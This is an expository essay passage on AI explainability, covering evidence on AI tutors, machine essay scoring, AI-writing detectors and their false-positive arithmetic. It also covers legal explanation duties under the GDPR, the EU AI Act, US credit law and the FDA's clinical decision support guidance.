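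An AI tutor can give accurate answers without helping students learn. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder pattern in a course on mathematical proof, where students with early access to an AI assistant scored 2.6 points higher on homework but no better than the others, and possibly a little worse, on a midterm without AI.

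Other experiments have been more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average gain across 14 earlier studies at 0.19 standard deviations. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains in preparing students for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Students in such an experiment sit down to be tutored, so the results show how well a tutor works when people use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Learning improved but course activity did not change, which suggests that an AI tool can help without increasing engagement.

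### Grades and the reasons for them

A pupil can ask again if a tutor makes a mistake, but a wrong grade stays on the record unless somebody changes it. Grading with a language model is at least based on the pupil's own work, unlike the formula used to set exam grades in England in 2020.

Human markers are an imperfect standard for judging language models that score essays. *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (Tate et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT with trained markers of school essays on a six-point scale. ChatGPT gave exactly the same score as a human about 40 percent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other about half the time. Newer models are much more capable, but disagreement between humans limits what any such comparison can show, because when a model and a marker differ by one point, either could be right.

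Average agreement can also hide unfairness. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 school essays. It gave scores almost a point lower than human markers did on average, and the gap was about a quarter of a point wider for Asian American students. Comparing the scores was enough to reveal this disparity but not to explain it, and a state would need to know the cause to fix the model.

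Some American states already use machines to score written answers. Texas introduced automated scoring on its state tests in the 2023–24 school year, with people rescoring about a quarter of the answers. School districts objected after a sharp rise in zero scores, although the state denied that automated scoring was responsible. In Massachusetts, an AI scoring system gave about 1,400 essays the wrong score in 2025. NBC Boston reported that a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem when she read her pupils' essays and saw that the scores did not fit them.

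That teacher didn't need an explanation of how the system worked, because she had the essays and knew what a good one looks like. But a pupil who sees only that an essay on a famine got three marks out of six can't tell what to improve or dispute. If the score comes with a comment that the second paragraph blames the war without giving evidence, the pupil can include evidence next time, or appeal by pointing to the evidence on the next page.

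The comment serves both purposes if it is true of the essay, whether or not it describes how the model calculated the score. Language models write such comments easily, but a fluent comment may make a wrong score look right, and a pupil who would have appealed may then accept it.

In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) argue that people should keep responsibility for the final decision when the stakes are high. That protects pupils only if the person re-marks the work. Clinicians who could see a program's answer often followed it when it was wrong, and a tired teacher with 30 essays to mark may do the same. If a pupil appeals, it would be safer to send the work to a marker who has not seen the machine's score.

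### Detectors of AI writing

In August 2023 Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a program that universities use to check for plagiarism. Its statement, *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*, cited both errors and opacity. Turnitin claimed that its detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing. At that rate, the detector could have wrongly flagged 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted in 2022. The university also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed information about how the detector determined whether writing was AI-generated.

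The figure of 750 assumes that people wrote all the papers, which was nearly true in 2022 because ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. Once some students use AI, the number of false accusations falls slightly, and the share of flags that are wrong matters more. The table assumes that the detector catches 85 percent of AI-written papers.

| Papers written by AI | Honest papers flagged | AI papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
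|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 735 | 1,275 | 37% |
| 10% | 675 | 6,375 | 10% |
| 30% | 525 | 19,125 | 3% |

A flag from the same detector is therefore much weaker evidence in a class where few students cheat. A professor who treats every flag as 99 percent certain assumes that only 1 percent of flagged papers are honest, when 1 percent is actually the share of honest papers that get flagged.

The risk also builds up over a degree. If a student writes 40 papers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students who write in a certain style. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven early detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent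 of these essays as AI-written.

Opacity does more harm here than in most of the medical cases. When Turnitin finds plagiarism, it shows the matching source, and anyone can compare the two texts. When it reports AI writing, the professor gets a percentage and some highlighted sentences but has nothing to check them against. The course of a patient's illness usually shows whether a diagnosis was right, but a university may never learn who wrote an essay. The student has to prove that they did not use AI, without knowing why the detector flagged the essay.

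A better explanation of why a detector flagged an essay might not help much. If Turnitin revealed that the essay had unusually even sentences and predictable words, the student could fairly reply that people write like that too. Drafts, an edit history or a conversation about the essay would be better evidence, and none of these requires anyone to understand the detector.

Vanderbilt cited both the detector's false positives and its opacity, so we can't tell from its decision which reason would have been enough. If the false-positive rate had been 1 in 100,000, the university could have expected fewer than one false accusation a year. If it had still refused to use the detector, opacity would have been the only reason.

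More than 40 percent of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 still used detectors in the 2024–25 school year, according to polling by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Turnitin advises against punishing a student based on its score alone, so a flag is a reason to ask questions. Some universities have gone further, such as Curtin University in Australia, which turned off Turnitin's detector from January 2026.

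### Is explainability a prerequisite for trust?

Kieser and colleagues say that the scientific literature frequently treats explainability as "a crucial prerequisite for trust in AI-based systems", and that this is particularly true in education. Their source is a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced a popular method of post-hoc explanation.

That paper contains a relevant experiment, but it was not about education and does not support the word "prerequisite". In it, 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, saw the husky-and-wolf program that relied on snow. Ten of them, more than a third, trusted the program before seeing any explanation of how it worked. Only three did after explanations revealed its reliance on snow. The explanations were useful because they reduced unwarranted trust.

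Kieser and colleagues also say that better explainability encourages acceptance and wider adoption, but cite no source. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, call interpretability "a natural necessity rather than an optional feature" in education, because decisions about pupils need a pedagogical justification. The studies they describe present methods for making models explainable, not evidence of what teachers or pupils do when an explanation is missing. Yu and colleagues also concede that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful.

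These two works offer little support for the claim as a prediction about behaviour, and the widespread use of chatbots and detectors counts against it. It is more plausible as a claim about what schools owe their pupils. Kieser and colleagues limit its strongest form to high-stakes uses such as exams and admissions, where a pupil may need to contest a decision. They are more relaxed about practice software, where a mistake does little harm.

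Even in high-stakes uses, some faults can be found only by counting errors. Kieser and colleagues imagine a program that warns teachers which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam. Its predictions are correct for 93 percent of the students, but it misses 20 of the 50 who fail. Even a perfectly clear explanation of each prediction might not reveal that the program misses two in five failing students.

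A direct test of the claim would give pupils the same machine-marked grades, with reasons for only half of them, and record how many pupils accept the grade, how many appeal and how many appeals succeed. The number of successful appeals is essential because, if pupils appealed less because they were given reasons, trust would seem to have risen even if more wrong grades were left in place.

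## When the law requires an explanation

A pupil who wants to know why a machine gave an essay three marks out of six may have to rely on the school's goodwill. But people in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the EU's highest court ruled on what that right includes.

### The phone contract

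An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as too low in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires.

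The company argued that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her suggested that she was a very good credit risk, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

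In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the company could not simply send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also could not refuse to explain because the calculation was too complicated. The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

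They also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a company requires a score of 50, and a 26-year-old who recently moved house scores 44.

| Change to the customer's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | refused |
| No recent move | 46 | refused |
| Aged 40 | 47 | refused |
| Lives in a different district | 52 | accepted |

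The customer now knows that the address was decisive and can object that it is weak evidence of whether they pay their bills. The company can produce the table by changing one entry at a time and running the program again, which is as easy with a neural network as with a score sheet. But this method can miss the reason. If a program refuses everyone who is under 30 or has recently moved, this customer would still be refused after either change alone, so the company would have to try both together.

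The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the company had to explain the difference.

The CJEU ruled that a company seeking to protect trade secrets or other customers' data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The judges rejected that rule because the GDPR requires a decision in each case.

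This right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU read this broadly in 2023, so that a credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The right probably doesn't cover a decision by a doctor who considers a risk score alongside other evidence. Someone could argue that it does if the doctor always follows the score, but neither ruling was about medicine.

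### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical and educational ones.

| Use | Why it counts as high-risk | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admissions, marking pupils' work, placing pupils at a level, watching for cheating during tests | on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
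| Ranking emergency patients by urgency, deciding who qualifies for public healthcare | on the same list | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices containing AI that an outside body must assess before sale | covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

None of these duties applied in December 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first two dates from 2 August 2026 and the third from 2 August 2027. The law firm Orrick attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards (*EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Orrick adds that a listed system already on sale before December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private school could therefore keep using an old marking program for years without the duties applying to it.

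Once the duties apply, makers will have to give users instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. In experiments, though, clinicians often accepted wrong advice they were free to reject. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, quote the requirement of "sufficient transparency to enable users to interpret the system's output", but point out that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and requires documentation rather than explanation tools. If the maker stated how many women with a mammography score of 10 turned out to have cancer, a hospital could probably interpret that score correctly without knowing how the network produced it.

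Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can ask whoever used the system what part it played and what the decision was mainly based on. A school might answer that the program proposed three marks for an essay, and that a teacher read the essay and agreed because its main claim had no evidence. This would tell the pupil what to dispute, but almost nothing about how the program works.

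Article 86 covers the listed uses, with one exception, but not medical devices as such. A pupil could invoke it over a failed exam, but a patient whose doctor had relied on a scan-reading program generally could not. This roughly matches the views of the British jurors, who thought explanations were more useful in hiring and criminal justice than in medicine.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The law firm White & Case writes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may have begun to apply on 2 August 2026, along with the provisions that the EU did not postpone. But a school would struggle to explain a program's role before the program's maker had to supply the documentation.

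### Why an American lender said no

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B require American lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for refusing them credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces both, warned that lenders could not excuse themselves by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022).

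In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned that lenders, who often choose reasons from a sample form, could do so only if those were the real reasons. According to *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, lenders had to give the factors they had actually scored, even surprising ones. For example, a lender whose program marks applicants down for shopping at discount stores cannot tick "insufficient income".

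In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents, but the act and Regulation B still require reasons. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency did not question the documents' content. The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective July 2026. None of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to explain a refusal.

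One of those changes does affect opaque models. The CFPB abolished the "effects test", which had allowed people to challenge a lending practice under Regulation B because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender had not intended that. Suppose a program refuses 30 percent of creditworthy women and 20 percent of equally creditworthy men. Each refused woman could receive a letter with a true and specific reason, but someone would have to compare the refusal rates for women and men to find the difference.

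Federal banking agencies also replaced their guidance on testing models in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes principles for validating models and monitoring their results. But the guidance excludes generative AI, and supervisors will not criticize banks for not following it. Lenders must by law explain a refusal, but this advice on checking whether the model works is voluntary.

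### The FDA's independent-review test

An explanation has a different function in American medical law, where it can help a software company avoid regulation. Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before sale. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains the four conditions for this exemption:

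1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the clinician to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

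For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state which information the software needs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and report the results. The clinician should also see the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is. They do not require that the clinician can follow every calculation, and a developer may describe the general method as machine learning.

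One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and suggests what to do next. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It fails the fourth condition because the doctor cannot see which information it used or which variables mattered most, and cannot tell whether the training patients resembled their own. The program is therefore a medical device. It is still legal, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

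Software for urgent decisions cannot escape regulation, however good its explanations, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review them. The agency also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The program that gave the man with chest pain a 22 percent risk would not be exempt because it showed no reasons, and perhaps also because the decision was urgent, as the doctor was about to send him home.

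The FDA relaxed its third condition in January 2026. Developers previously had to offer a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, but the agency will now not enforce its rules against software that makes a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Covington, another law firm, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

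A language model that recommends a treatment, links to the guideline and points to the relevant blood test might meet the FDA's standard, since a doctor can check both. But the FDA does not require the displayed reasons to be the ones that produced the recommendation. The CJEU's standard is stricter on this point because it concerns the procedure the company actually applied.

### Three legal demands

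These laws make three demands that people often run together as "explainability".

| Demand | Where it appears | Can an opaque but accurate system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act, American credit law | often, if its owner can vary the inputs |
| Documentation of the system | AI Act, the FDA's fourth condition | yes, if the maker is willing to disclose enough |
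| Proof of performance | FDA review of devices, accuracy duties in the AI Act | yes |

Accurate black boxes can meet the demand for proof most easily, as the eye-screening program IDx-DR did.

Documentation is mainly a problem for systems that are opaque because their developers keep the details secret. A few pages are enough to describe a neural network's training data, intended patients and error rate. Abgrall and colleagues suggest a "model facts" sheet for clinicians that would also compare the model with simpler, more interpretable ones. Rudin's milder proposal would make that comparison compulsory. Epic could have documented its original sepsis model just as easily, and the documentation would have shown that antibiotics were among the predictors.

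Reasons for a single decision are harder to give, and how hard depends on the data. A lender can change the entries in a credit file one at a time to see which ones affect the decision, but an essay has no such separate entries. If an exam board deleted a paragraph and had a language model mark the essay again, the mark might fall because the argument no longer made sense, even if the paragraph had earned no marks itself. The board could instead ask the model for its reasons, but the answer, though fluent, may not describe how the model chose the mark. An accurate marking program could therefore fail the CJEU's standard if a court applied it to such a case.

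An open system can satisfy the first two demands and still be bad. Ofqual documented its 2020 grading formula in detail and could have explained any pupil's grade faithfully, but its own test showed that many of the grades would be wrong.

### Barrier or paperwork

The best test of whether such laws prevent the use of opaque AI would be to compare the use of similar systems before and after a rule took effect. Without that comparison, the evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that opaque systems remain in use.

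The AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun, so they cannot yet have forced any system out of a European hospital or school, although some buyers may have held back in anticipation. Abgrall and colleagues describe an opaque product for operating theatres, the Hypotension Prediction Index. It warns of low blood pressure by analysing the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, using variables selected from millions of candidates, and its output has no straightforward physiological explanation.

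American rules have not prevented the use of opaque systems either. The CFPB issued its warnings because lenders were already using complex models. The FDA's guidance classifies sepsis alerts as devices, and Covington describes the agency's overall approach to time-critical software as unchanged since 2022. Yet hundreds of hospitals have kept using Epic's sepsis alert.

Some of the rules can prevent a system from being used. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused somebody cannot legally send the required letter, so it has to find a way to extract the reasons or use another model. The GDPR also bars fully automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. That restriction applies to a readable score sheet as much as to a neural network.

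The FDA's test probably has the strongest influence on how companies design their products, because a company that shows clinicians the basis for its advice may avoid a review before sale. Showing the basis is useful if clinicians can check it, as with a link to a guideline. But the maker of a black box may have to prove its accuracy to the FDA, while the maker of a less accurate program with good explanations does not. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software publish their test results, but it does not check those results before hospitals start using the program. This exemption is rather generous, given how often clinicians in experiments followed wrong advice that came with an explanation.
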